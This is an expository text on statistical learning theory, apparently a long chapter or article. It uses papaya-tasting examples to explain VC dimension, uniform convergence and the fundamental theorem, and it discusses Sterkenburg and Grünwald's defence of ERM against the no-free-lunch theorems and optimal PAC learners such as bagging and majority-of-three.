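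Suppose two newcomers each taste 5,000 papayas and use a class of 1,000 hypotheses. The best hypothesis has a risk of 0.04 in one class and 0.44 in the other. Both newcomers have the same guarantee, an expected excess of at most 0.026, because the formula depends only on the number of hypotheses and the number of examples. Their expected risks are therefore bounded by 0.066 and 0.466. The first newcomer can expect to be right about almost every papaya, while the second may do little better than a coin toss. Tasting more papayas could bring the second bound closer to 0.44, but never below it.

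A finite class can still be far too large for the bound to be practical. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most 10⁹ bits can compute, and call it a reasonably mild restriction. To bring the bound on excess risk down to 0.05, a learner needs about 139 examples for every bit used to specify a hypothesis, or about 139 billion examples for this class.

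### Representative samples

The bound above is an average over samples, whereas the comparative guarantee requires a near-best risk with probability at least 1−δ. To get from one to the other, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a sample ε-representative if the empirical error of every hypothesis in H is within ε of its risk. On a sample that is ε/2-representative, ERM cannot go far wrong:

$$L_D(\hat h)\leq L_S(\hat h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\leq L_S(h^*)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\leq L_D(h^*)+\varepsilon.$$

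For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any given hypothesis is off by more than ε/2. The chance that at least one of them is off is no greater than the sum of these chances, which is at most 2|H|e^(−mε²/2). This is at most δ once

$$m\geq\frac{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 hypotheses, an accuracy of 0.05 and a confidence of 99 percent, 9,765 papayas are enough.

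If some hypothesis in H has zero risk, far fewer examples are enough. ERM then always returns a hypothesis that makes no errors on the sample. A hypothesis with risk above ε makes no errors on m examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Summing this bound over the class shows that ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples suffice, or 231 papayas for the same accuracy and confidence.

A class H has the uniform convergence property if, for all ε and δ, there is a sample size such that, for every distribution D, a sample of at least that size is ε-representative with probability at least 1−δ. Sterkenburg describes this as a guarantee that "what you see is what you get", a phrase he takes from the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin. The guarantee covers all hypotheses in H at once, so it applies to whichever one the learner chooses, by ERM or any other method.

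Uniform convergence also lets the learner estimate how good the class is. On an ε-representative sample, the lowest empirical error in H is within ε of the lowest risk in H. The newcomer with the poor class would see an empirical error between 0.41 and 0.44 on average, which could be a reason to try another class. This guarantee, too, applies to the method rather than to any particular result.

### Counting labelings instead of hypotheses

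If H is infinite, the sum over its members has no useful bound, so the proofs above fail. But some infinite classes are learnable. Suppose the newcomer considers only softness cutoffs, which label a papaya tasty if its softness exceeds some number a. There are infinitely many cutoffs, but on m papayas of different softness they produce only m+1 labelings. Any two cutoffs between the same two consecutive papayas, ordered by softness, have the same empirical error.

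They may still have different risks, since risk depends on fruit outside the sample. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) explains how Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem with a "ghost sample", a second sample of m examples that exists only in the proof. If a hypothesis's empirical error on the real sample is far from its risk, its error on the ghost sample is probably close to its risk, so the two errors probably differ. So it is enough to show that large differences between the two errors are unlikely, and those differences depend only on how H labels 2m instances.

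Both samples come from D, so swapping the i-th example of one with the i-th example of the other does not change any probabilities. We can therefore hold the 2m examples fixed and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example belongs to which sample. For any one labeling, the difference between the two empirical errors is then an average of m independent terms with mean zero, and Hoeffding's inequality applies again. Let τ_H(m) be the largest number of labelings that H produces on any m instances. Adding up the chances over all labelings of the 2m instances gives, whenever mε² ≥ 2,

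$$P\big(\text{some } h\in H \text{ has } |L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\;\leq\;4\,\tau_H(2m)\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

The exponential factor shrinks quickly as m grows, so if τ_H grows only like a power of m, the product goes to zero and H has the uniform convergence property.

The VC dimension shows which classes have this property. A class H shatters a finite set of instances if it produces every possible labeling of that set. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. A class with VC dimension d shatters at least one set of size d, but need not shatter every set of that size.

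| Class | Numbers that specify a hypothesis | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Softness cutoffs | 1 | 1 |
| Linear separators in the color-softness plane | 3 | 3 |
| Rectangles in the color-softness plane | 4 | 4 |
| Sine classifiers | 1 | infinite |

Cutoffs can label a single papaya either way, but no cutoff labels the softer of two papayas bad and the firmer one good. A linear separator divides the plane with a straight line and labels the fruit on one side tasty. Lines can split three papayas in every possible way unless all three lie on one line, but they cannot do this for any four. If one of the four lies within the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. Otherwise the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line can separate the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other. Rectangles shatter four papayas arranged in a diamond, but they cannot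 shatter any five, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest papayas also contains the rest.

In these three cases the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but for the sine classifiers it does not. Each sine classifier has a single parameter θ and gives a number x the label 1 if sin(θx) is positive. For any choice of labels on the instances 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, a suitable θ is π times the sum of 1 and 10^i for every instance 10^-i labeled 0. The labels 1, 0, 1 give θ = 101π, and the sines of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π are positive, negative and positive, as required. This works for any number of instances, so one parameter is enough to fit any labels on them.

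A sine class needs unlimited precision to shatter arbitrarily large sets. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that a computer that stores a parameter in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ hypotheses. A sine class stored this way can shatter at most 64 instances, and by the finite-class bound its expected excess risk after 5,000 examples is below 0.07. The drawback of measuring a class this way is that the bound depends on how the computer represents numbers.

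A class with many parameters can also have a modest VC dimension. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of linear separators that must keep a minimum distance, called the margin, from every instance. If all instances lie within a ball of radius R and the margin is at least ρ, the VC dimension is essentially at most 4R²/ρ² + 1, regardless of the number of features. With a million features and a margin of one tenth of the radius, this bound is 401, while the VC dimension without the margin requirement is 1,000,001.

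What makes the VC dimension so useful is a result known as Sauer's lemma, which several mathematicians found independently. If H has VC dimension d, then

$$\tau_H(m)\leq\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i},$$

which grows no faster than the d-th power of m. On 100 papayas, a class of VC dimension 3 produces at most 166,751 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labelings.

To prove the lemma, we show by induction on the size of C that on any finite set C, H produces at most as many labelings as there are subsets of C that it shatters, counting the empty set as shattered. We remove one instance c from C and assume that the claim holds for the smaller set. Let a be the number of labelings that H produces on the remaining instances, and let b be the number of those that occur with both labels for c. Then H produces a + b labelings of C. By the assumption, H shatters at least a subsets that do not contain c. The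 claim also applies to the hypotheses that produce the b labelings, so these hypotheses shatter at least b subsets of the remaining instances. Since each of the b labelings occurs with both labels for c, H also shatters each of these subsets with c added. H therefore shatters at least a + b subsets of C. None of the shattered subsets has more than d members, so their number is at most the sum in the lemma, which counts all subsets of C with at most d members.

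### The fundamental theorem

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning ties these notions together. For any class H of binary classifiers, the following statements are equivalent:

- H has the uniform convergence property.
- ERM satisfies the comparative guarantee for H, however it breaks ties.
- Some algorithm satisfies the comparative guarantee for H.
- Some algorithm satisfies the conditional guarantee for H.
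- The VC dimension of H is finite.

As shown earlier, a finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, by Sauer's lemma and the ghost-sample bound. Uniform convergence implies that ERM satisfies the comparative guarantee, which in turn implies the conditional one. It remains to show that no algorithm satisfies the conditional guarantee if the VC dimension is infinite. For every sample size m, such a class shatters some set of 2m instances. The worst-case no-free-lunch argument applies to that set, and every labeling it uses comes from a hypothesis in H. So for any algorithm there is a situation in which some hypothesis in H has zero risk, but the algorithm has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

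Sterkenburg credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with linking VC dimension to uniform convergence in 1971, and Blumer and colleagues with connecting it to PAC learning in the 1980s.

The theorem also has a quantitative version. If H has VC dimension d, the number of examples needed for the comparative guarantee is

$$m_H(\varepsilon,\delta)\;\approx\;\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to constant factors that are the same for all classes. Confidence is cheap, since going from a 1 percent chance of failure to one in a million only triples ln(1/δ). Accuracy is expensive, since halving ε quadruples the whole expression. A lower VC dimension means a stronger guarantee, which is the starting point of an argument for preferring simple classes.

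No algorithm can reduce this number of examples by more than a constant factor, so ERM is close to the best possible for the comparative guarantee. For the conditional guarantee, the known bounds for ERM exceed the lower bound by a factor of up to about ln(1/ε), so other learners might need fewer examples.

These equivalences hold for binary classification and some other problems, such as regression with squared loss, but not for learning in general. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) describes a more general problem in which uniform convergence and ERM both fail but another method succeeds.

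### One sample size for every situation

The comparative guarantee requires a single sample size m_H(ε, δ) to work for every distribution D. The class of all classifiers on an infinite domain is not learnable under this requirement because it shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite.

The order matters if, for example, there are infinitely many kinds of papaya, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the kind fully determines the taste. A newcomer memorizes the taste of each kind they try. If n kinds are equally common and the others never occur, the expected share of fruit of an untasted kind after m tastings is (1−1/n)^m. Getting this below 5 percent takes about 3,000 tastings for a thousand kinds and about three million for a million kinds. Some sample size is enough for any given D, but the required size has no upper limit across all D, so no single size always works. With softness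 cutoffs, a single sample size does work for every D, even though there are infinitely many possible papayas there too.

Uniform convergence fails for the class of all classifiers. In the earlier example where no two papayas are alike, for every sample the class contains a hypothesis that memorizes the sample but has a risk of 1/2. So no sample is ε-representative for any ε below 1/2, and ERM may well return the memorizing hypothesis.

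Excluding odd-looking classifiers does not solve the problem because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note, a polynomial can also memorize the examples. With one feature x and tasty examples at x₁, …, x_k, the polynomial −(x−x₁)²⋯(x−x_k)² is zero at those points and negative everywhere else, so labeling a papaya tasty where the polynomial is at least zero reproduces the memorizing hypothesis. The class of all polynomial separators therefore has infinite VC dimension, although the class of those up to any fixed degree has finite VC dimension.

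Because m_H has to cover even the least favorable D, it is often larger than a particular D requires. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe Rademacher complexity, which takes D into account. It measures how well, on average, the best-fitting hypothesis in H matches random labels on instances drawn from D. Bounds based on it are usually much sharper than those based on VC dimension, but they vary with D.

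D also appears on both sides of the comparative bound, so changing D changes both the learner's risk and the risk it is compared with. If the taste of every papaya were a fair coin toss, unrelated to color and softness, every hypothesis would have a risk of 1/2. ERM would then satisfy the guarantee with an estimation error of zero but still mislabel half of all papayas.

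## Algorithms that take the model as an input

ERM needs a set of candidate rules as well as data. Suppose two newcomers to the simplified island taste the same 5,000 papayas. One considers only rules based on color, the other only rules based on softness. ERM will almost surely lead the first to call orange papayas tasty and green ones not, and the second to call soft papayas tasty and firm ones not. They disagree on half of all the fruit, although they applied the same method to the same sample.

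Sterkenburg and Grünwald build their answer to the no-free-lunch theorems on this observation. They call an algorithm data-only if it is a function of the sample, and model-dependent if it is a function of the sample and a model:

$$\text{data-only: } S\mapsto h,\qquad\qquad \text{model-dependent: } (S,H)\mapsto h.$$

ERM is model-dependent. Fixing a particular class H turns it into a data-only algorithm, which we can write as ERM_H. The two newcomers used the same model-dependent algorithm but different data-only ones.

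### The argument

Wolpert had claimed that standard learning methods have no more formal justification than their opposites. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply, applied to ERM, runs as follows:

1. The no-free-lunch theorems are about data-only algorithms.
2. ERM, as textbooks define it, is model-dependent.
3. All we can reasonably ask of a model-dependent algorithm is that it do about as well as possible relative to whatever model it receives.
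4. ERM provably does so, for every class that is small enough for the sample.
5. The opposite method, which picks the hypothesis with the most errors on the sample, provably does not.
6. Therefore ERM has a justification that its opposite lacks.

By the no-free-lunch theorems, for each class H there is a situation in which ERM_H does badly and some other data-only algorithm does well. In the textbook proof, the other algorithm always returns the true labeling f, which is what ERM does with the one-member class {f}. So the algorithm that fails and the one that succeeds can be the same rule, ERM, with different models. The models have to differ because no method that chooses from H can do much better than ERM_H.

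This answer works only if the model does not come from the sample. If a newcomer looks at the data and then chooses a class by a fixed recipe, the recipe and ERM together form a data-only algorithm, and the theorems apply to it. The guarantee for ERM also fails. Suppose again that half of all papayas are tasty and no two are alike. After tasting 5,000 of them, the newcomer writes down a class of two hypotheses, one that memorizes the sample and one with a risk of 0.3. ERM returns the first, whose risk is 0.5, so the excess risk is 0.2. If the newcomer had fixed the class in advance, the expected excess risk would have been at most 0.008.

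The argument depends mainly on the claim about what we can reasonably ask, which is philosophical. Sterkenburg and Grünwald support it with work on the problem of induction. Hume held that every inductive inference relies on the principle that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that Hume had confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one. Samir Okasha argued along similar lines that no general rule leads from data alone to the right beliefs, but he accepted Bayes's rule for updating probabilities because its result depends on a prior as well as on the data.

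Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that we can keep general rules of induction as long as they take local assumptions as an input. A poor hypothesis class is then a defect of the input, not of the rule. Someone who only wants accurate predictions may find this unsatisfying, since a good rule with a poor class still predicts badly. Sterkenburg grants that no model has an absolute justification, of the form "works well whenever". The argument is about whether the rule can have a justification even though the model has none.

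### Maximizing the error

The opposite method is empirical risk maximization, or anti-ERM. Its guarantee is a mirror image of ERM's. For any hypothesis h, let its reversal be the hypothesis that gives every instance the other label. If h has risk r, its reversal has risk 1−r, and the same holds for empirical error. So the hypothesis with the most errors in H is the reversal of the one with the fewest errors in the class of reversals. That class has as many members as H, so ERM's bound applies to it unchanged. Writing ȟ for the hypothesis that anti-ERM returns, we get

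$$\mathbf{E}_{S\sim D^m}[L_D(\check h)]\;\geq\;\max_{h\in H}L_D(h)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2m}}.$$

Anti-ERM therefore converges to the worst hypothesis in the class at the same rate as ERM converges to the best. On the simplified island, the four color-only hypotheses have risks of 0.30, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.70. With 5,000 papayas, the square root is 0.012, so the expected risk is at most 0.312 for ERM and at least 0.688 for anti-ERM.

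Sterkenburg and Grünwald say it would be "an aberration" if ERM, which finds nearly the best of the user's hypotheses, were no better justified than anti-ERM, which finds nearly the worst. They add that ERM's advantage depends on a definite condition, that the class has small enough complexity, and that nobody has formulated such a condition in favor of anti-ERM with the same class.

The condition matters because neither method has a useful guarantee for the class of all classifiers on an infinite domain. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that ERM cannot learn a class this rich, and that a user who wants such a class should choose another method, such as one that weighs fit against complexity.

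### Why the two tie on average

According to the Wolpert-Schaffer theorem, ERM and anti-ERM both have an expected error of 1/2 on unseen instances under the uniform average over learning situations. Yet the bounds above, which hold in every situation and hence also on average, seem to show that ERM is much better than anti-ERM.

Wolpert's own explanation was that the two results measure different things, since the no-free-lunch theorem counts only instances outside the sample and learning theory counts all of them. But in large domains the difference nearly vanishes. Suppose that an instance consists of b yes-or-no features and that all 2^b combinations are equally common. A sample of m examples contains at most m of these combinations, so a new instance is already in the sample with probability at most m/2^b. The two measures can differ only because of such repeats:

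$$\big|L_{D\setminus S}(A(S))-L_D(A(S))\big|\;\leq\;m\,2^{-b}.$$

With 40 features and a million examples, the difference is less than one in a million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 2006 result by Roos and colleagues that the two measures are often very close even when some instances are much more common than others.

The solution is that all the hypotheses in the class H have nearly the same average risk, so there is almost no difference between the nearly best hypothesis that ERM finds and the nearly worst one that anti-ERM finds. Let ε be the square root in the two bounds and γ the largest possible difference between the two measures. Under the uniform average, ERM has an ordinary risk of at least 1/2 − γ. Its risk is also at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in H. So the best hypothesis has an average risk of at least 1/2 − ε − γ, and by the same reasoning the worst has one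 of at most 1/2 + ε + γ. (In this notation, the paper prints the margin as ε(1+γ), but the two errors add.) For 1,000 hypotheses and a million examples, the average risk of the best hypothesis is at least 0.498 and that of the worst is at most 0.502.

We can check this without using ERM. Under the uniform average, the label probabilities at different instances are independent, so the risk of any fixed hypothesis is an average of 2⁴⁰ independent numbers, each with mean 1/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that even one of 1,000 hypotheses has a risk more than 0.000003 away from 1/2 is below one in 100,000. So whatever class of this size the user chooses, almost certainly none of its hypotheses predicts noticeably better than chance.

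A version of the paradox remains if we drop the uniform average. Since ERM and anti-ERM tie on average but do not always perform equally, anti-ERM must do better in some situations. For example, suppose that exactly four of eight kinds of oatmeal are tasty, the class contains only "every kind is tasty" and "no kind is tasty", and the learner has tried six kinds chosen at random. If four of the six were tasty, ERM predicts that the two untried kinds are tasty too, but both are bad, so ERM is wrong about both and anti-ERM is right. If only two were tasty, ERM predicts that the untried kinds are bad, but both are tasty, so anti-ERM is right again. If three were tasty, each method gets one of the two untried kinds right. The expected error on untried kinds is 5/7 for ERM and 2/7 for anti-ERM.

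Both hypotheses in this class have an ordinary risk of exactly 1/2, so there is nothing to learn here either. Anti-ERM's advantage also depends on the domain being small. With 2⁴⁰ kinds of oatmeal, half of them tasty, trying a million would leave the untried kinds almost evenly divided, and both methods would have an error of about 1/2.

Subtracting one bound from the other shows that anti-ERM can have lower ordinary risk than ERM only if the best and worst hypotheses in H differ in risk by less than 2ε, which is about 0.05 for 1,000 hypotheses and 5,000 examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider the case in which ERM does worse than random guessing and anti-ERM does better, and show that every hypothesis in the class must then have a risk within about ε of 1/2. Anti-ERM could also do slightly better than ERM in a useful class, such as one where every hypothesis has a risk of about 0.04,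 but it hardly matters which hypothesis the learner picks from such a class.

### Trust in past success

A reviewer of the 2021 paper objected that ERM is biased whatever class it receives, because it assumes that hypotheses that have done well will continue to do well, while anti-ERM assumes the reverse. If so, the rule itself makes a substantive assumption about the world, and we can no longer treat it as neutral and attribute all the bias to the model.

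Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this is a kind of bias. They call it a "meta-bias" because it concerns the success of hypotheses and not the data directly. But they attribute it to the learning problem, which specifies i.i.d. data. Under that assumption, trusting past success is provably good and distrusting it is provably bad. They note that one can relax the assumption to stationarity, where the probabilities stay the same over time, but not much further.

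Suppose that a blight turns every tasty papaya bad and every bad one tasty after the newcomer has finished tasting. A hypothesis that had risk r now has risk 1−r, so the risk of the color rule that ERM chose rises from 0.30 to 0.70, and the risk of the one that anti-ERM chose falls from 0.70 to 0.30. Anti-ERM is therefore the right method under the assumption that the labels will reverse after training.

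Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, likewise divides inference in machine learning into two components: the assumption that the world will not change drastically, and a set of "canons" that narrow down the possible hypotheses. Neither can replace the other. The no-free-lunch theorems hold even when the data are i.i.d., so assuming that the future will resemble the past does not determine what to predict unless the hypotheses are also restricted. And as the blight example shows, a good hypothesis class does not help if the future is unlike the sample.

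The reply preserves the comparison between ERM and anti-ERM but makes it less general. In *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025), Sterkenburg concedes that the i.i.d. assumption is "clearly not fully domain-general" and that theorists adopt it partly for mathematical convenience. ERM's justification is relative to both a learning problem and a model. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) examines settings where some assumptions make induction possible but the data come from a complex social system.

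### Is every algorithm optimal relative to some model?

In the breakfast example, each of the 128 prediction rules makes no mistakes in exactly one of the eight histories, so each is optimal relative to a model if we take that history as the model. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly observe that any prior amounts to a preference for simple data in some language, because we can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favors. If being optimal relative to a model required only that some suitable model exist, every algorithm would qualify, and the notion would not distinguish between algorithms.

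The claim for ERM puts the quantifiers in a different order:

- The empty claim: for every algorithm, there is a model relative to which it does well.
- The claim for ERM: there is one rule that, for every model of a certain kind, does well relative to that model.

Sterkenburg likewise describes the guarantee as covering every model of the right form, so a rule must meet it for whichever class the user picks. Once the sample is large enough, anti-ERM fails to meet it for every class whose best and worst hypotheses differ noticeably in risk. A rule that acts like ERM on most classes but like anti-ERM on a few also fails to meet the guarantee.

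For the comparative guarantee, even the weaker claim is false. A counterexample is anti-ERM with the class that contains only "every papaya is tasty" and "no papaya is tasty". In every situation, one of these hypotheses has a risk of at least 1/2, so with enough data anti-ERM has an expected risk of nearly 1/2 or more. But any hypothesis we choose as a benchmark has zero risk in some situation. So anti-ERM with this two-hypothesis class does not satisfy the comparative guarantee for any class.

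The order of the quantifiers does not remove every trivial case, however. A rule could take a data-only algorithm as its "model" and run it. For every such model, the rule does exactly as well as the model, but this guarantee is worthless. ERM's guarantee is just as worthless when the class has only one member. It gains content when the class has many members and the user does not know which is best, because the rule then has to find out from the data, and the user could not have had the same guarantee by choosing a member blindly.

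Even then, the argument gives a reason to prefer ERM to anti-ERM, but not to every other sensible rule. For example, a rule that throws away half of the sample and applies ERM to the rest also does well relative to every small class, but needs twice as many examples.

### Where the algorithm ends and the model begins

We can always turn a function of two arguments into a function of one by fixing the other, and we can write any function of one argument as a function of two. The distinction between algorithm and model may therefore depend only on how we choose to write the function. Support vector machines, a widely used family of classifiers, are a good test of this concern because users often treat them as needing only data.

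A support vector machine comes with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two instances are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the kernel implicitly determines a list of basis functions φ₁, φ₂, …, and that the machine chooses among linear combinations of them, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ(x). It labels an instance according to the sign of f. If we write the labels as +1 and −1, the standard machine chooses the weights that minimize

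$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\;1-y_i f(x_i)\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_j w_j^2.$$

The first sum is the hinge loss, which is used in place of the number of errors because it is easier to minimize. It is zero only if every example lies on the correct side of the boundary with some margin. The second sum penalizes large weights, and the user chooses λ to set the strength of the penalty.

The support vector machine is therefore a form of ERM with a specific model, which the user can change by choosing a different kernel, without changing the learning rule. With a linear kernel, the boundary in the color-softness plane is a straight line. A quadratic kernel adds the squares and the product of the two features, so the boundary can also be an ellipse. If the tasty papayas are those of middling color and softness, only the quadratic kernel can separate them from the rest.

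It is less clear whether the penalty belongs to the rule or to the model. We can count it as part of the rule, or we can restrict the model to combinations with small weights and have the rule minimize the hinge loss among them. For any given sample, some limit on the weights gives the same result as the penalty. But that limit varies from sample to sample, so a fixed penalty and a fixed limit are different algorithms, and each needs its own theorem.

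This also answers the worry that the line is arbitrary. A data-only algorithm can be split into a rule and a model in countless ways, but very few of these splits come with a substantive guarantee that covers every model the rule could be given. The argument does not apply to algorithms for which no such split is available. Sterkenburg and Grünwald claim only that many standard algorithms are model-dependent, and they count nearest-neighbor methods and neural networks among the unclear cases. Sterkenburg later wrote that the distinction between a general rule and its inductive bias becomes blurry in practice.

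### Who supplies the model

Later debate has focused more on where the model comes from than on the rule. The philosopher Ravit Dotan argued in 2021 that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis over another without further assumptions. Other scientific virtues, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that does not rely on accuracy, and Dotan proposed that moral and social values provide one. Gabbrielle Johnson reached a related conclusion in 2024 from the general point that data never determine a theory.

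Sterkenburg replies that the missing assumptions can be beliefs about the subject being studied. In his example, adapted from John Norton, a chemist infers from the crystal form of one sample of a salt that all samples of it have that form. The inference relies on the principle that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form, which the chemist accepts because it seems true of crystals. Similarly, a user can choose a hypothesis class because they expect it to contain an accurate hypothesis. Sterkenburg agrees with Dotan and Johnson that other considerations, including computational convenience, always affect the choice too. His reply shows that accuracy can guide the choice of a model, but not that the user's beliefs are correct.

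Ebtekar and colleagues object that learning theory gives a reason to use a small class but doesn't identify which one. In their earlier example, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and its value at 0 is unknown. One class contains all functions of the form a₁x + a₀, and another contains all functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, both computed modulo 19. Each class has 361 members, exactly one of which fits the data. ERM predicts 0 with the first class and 9 with the second.

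Ebtekar and colleagues constructed the second class to fit the three observations, so it looks contrived, but someone could have written it down beforehand, and then the bound for ERM would have been the same for both classes. The first class does well and the second badly if the true function is the simple one, and the reverse is true if it is the cubic one. This is consistent with Sterkenburg and Grünwald's argument that the same rule is right for both users, but the users still have to decide between 0 and 9 by their choice of class.

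## What it means to be optimal relative to a class

With enough examples, ERM comes within ε of the best hypothesis in H, but another algorithm might get there with fewer. An algorithm is optimal relative to H if no other can promise the same accuracy and confidence from a smaller sample. The benchmark is the smallest sample size at which any algorithm at all has the guarantee:

$$m^*_H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\min\Big\{m:\ \text{some } A \text{ satisfies } P_{S\sim D^m}\big[L_D(A(S))\le \min_{h\in H}L_D(h)+\varepsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta \text{ for every } D\Big\}.$$

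This is the minimax sample complexity of H. The algorithm may depend on H and may return any classifier, but its guarantee must hold even for the least favorable D. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines it for the realizable case.

Occasionally the number is easy to find. If H contains only "every papaya is tasty" and "no papaya is tasty", and one of them is true, the learner needs exactly one papaya. For richer classes, theorists usually know the number only up to a constant factor. They get an upper bound by analyzing one algorithm and a lower bound by an argument that applies to every algorithm.

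### Lower bounds from a shattered set

The lower bounds refine the worst-case no-free-lunch argument. They use a set of d instances that H shatters, in which one instance has probability 1−8ε and the other d−1 share the remaining 8ε equally. Since H contains every labeling of the set, the problem is realizable whatever the labels are.

Suppose the sample has at most (d−1)/(32ε) examples. On average, at most (d−1)/4 of them are rare instances, so at least three quarters of the rare instances remain unseen. As in the earlier proof, some labeling makes the learner do no better than guessing on the unseen ones, so its expected risk is at least 8ε × 3/4 × 1/2 = 3ε. The rare instances contribute at most 8ε to the risk, so under that labeling the risk exceeds ε with probability at least 2/7.

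Higher confidence also requires more examples. Suppose two hypotheses disagree only about an instance whose probability is just above ε. A sample of m examples misses that instance with probability of about (1−ε)^m, and the learner then cannot tell which hypothesis is true. To keep the chance of missing it below δ, the learner needs at least ((1−ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples. Together, the two arguments give a lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε for the realizable case.

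In the agnostic case the labels can be noisy, so tasting a kind of papaya once is no longer enough to determine the best label for it. Suppose that d kinds are equally common and that each is tasty with probability either 1/2 + c or 1/2 − c. Telling the two probabilities apart takes on the order of 1/c² tastings of each kind, or d/c² in total. With far fewer, the learner gets a sizable share of the kinds wrong and has an excess risk of order c. This is why the agnostic sample size grows as 1/ε², while the realizable one grows only as 1/ε.

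### Why it can help to leave the class

In the realizable case, ERM needs at most on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which exceeds the lower bound by a logarithmic factor. For some classes, no proper learner, meaning one that always returns a member of H, can avoid this factor. An improper learner may return any classifier.

*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* describes the type of class that theorists use to show this. Suppose there are 1,010 kinds of papaya, and H contains every hypothesis that calls exactly ten kinds bad. Its VC dimension is 10. One of these hypotheses is true. Its ten bad kinds never reach the market, and the other 1,000 kinds are equally common there. After 3,000 tastings, all of them good, about 50 of the market kinds are still untasted, and the learner can't distinguish them from the ten bad ones. A proper learner has to call ten kinds bad. Even if it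 picks only untasted kinds, on average about eight of the ten will be good kinds that are on sale, so its risk is about 0.8 percent. It would take about 4,600 tastings (1,000 × ln 100) to leave only ten market kinds untasted. The logarithm in the general bound arises in the same way.

Another learner calls a kind bad only after tasting a bad papaya of that kind. It usually calls fewer than ten kinds bad, so its hypothesis usually lies outside H. It errs only on bad kinds it has not tasted. After m tastings, a bad kind with probability p adds p(1−p)^m to the expected risk, which is less than 1/(em) for every p. Since there are ten bad kinds, the expected risk after 3,000 tastings is at most about 0.12 percent for any distribution, and it is zero on the market just described.

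*Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) notes that choosing a hypothesis outside the class may seem counterintuitive when the true hypothesis is known to be in it. In the example, the learner knows that exactly ten kinds are bad, but naming ten before it has enough data to identify them only adds mistakes.

### From hundreds of votes to three

That improper learner was designed for one class. Hanneke found a method that removes the logarithmic factor for every class of finite VC dimension. The method uses ERM to train a hypothesis on each of many subsamples, then returns their majority vote. It builds on work by Hans Simon, who had nearly closed the gap in 2015.

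The method splits the sample into four quarters and forms three groups of overlapping subsamples. Each group leaves out a different one of the last three quarters, which every subsample in the other two groups contains in full. Within each group, the method splits the first quarter again in the same way. If one group's vote is wrong in some region, the quarter that group left out contains fresh examples from the region, and the hypotheses in the other groups were trained to fit them. Those hypotheses are therefore seldom wrong in the same places. The overall vote can err only where a group's vote and a fair number of hypotheses from other groups err together, so its risk is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

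For 4,096 examples, Hanneke's method combines the votes of 729 classifiers. Larsen showed that bagging, a practical method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is also optimal. Bagging draws each subsample at random from the original sample, with replacement. Larsen proved that 18 ln(2m/δ) subsamples are enough, which is 246 for the same sample and 99 percent confidence.

*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) reduced the number of hypotheses in the vote to three. The learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, finds a hypothesis in H for each block that makes no errors on it, and takes the majority vote. Earlier work had proved that this learner is optimal on average and conjectured that it also has the optimal high-probability bound.

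Let p(x) be the probability, over the draw of a block, that the hypothesis trained on it is wrong about x. The blocks are independent, so two given hypotheses are both wrong about x with probability p(x)². The vote is wrong only where at least two of them are, so its expected risk is at most three times the average of p(x)². Rawal and Zhivotovskiy show that few instances can have a high p(x). With k examples in each block and x drawn at random,

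$$P\big[p(x)>a\big]\;\leq\;\frac{160}{ak}\Big(d\ln\frac{e}{a}+1\Big)\qquad\text{for every } a \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

The average of p(x)² is the integral of 2a·P[p(x) > a] over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound on P[p(x) > a], leaving at most 320(2d+1)/k, with no logarithm of the sample size. The average of p(x), which is the expected risk of a single hypothesis, is the same integral without the factor 2a, so the 1/a remains, and so do logarithmic factors. A similar argument applied to higher moments gives a high-probability bound.

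In the papaya market, suppose each of the three hypotheses picks ten kinds at random from those missing from its block of 1,000 tastings and calls them bad. Each hypothesis then has a risk of about 1 percent. Any two of them are both wrong on only about 0.01 percent of the fruit, so the majority vote of the three has a risk of about 0.03 percent. A single proper hypothesis trained on all 3,000 tastings had a risk of 0.8 percent.

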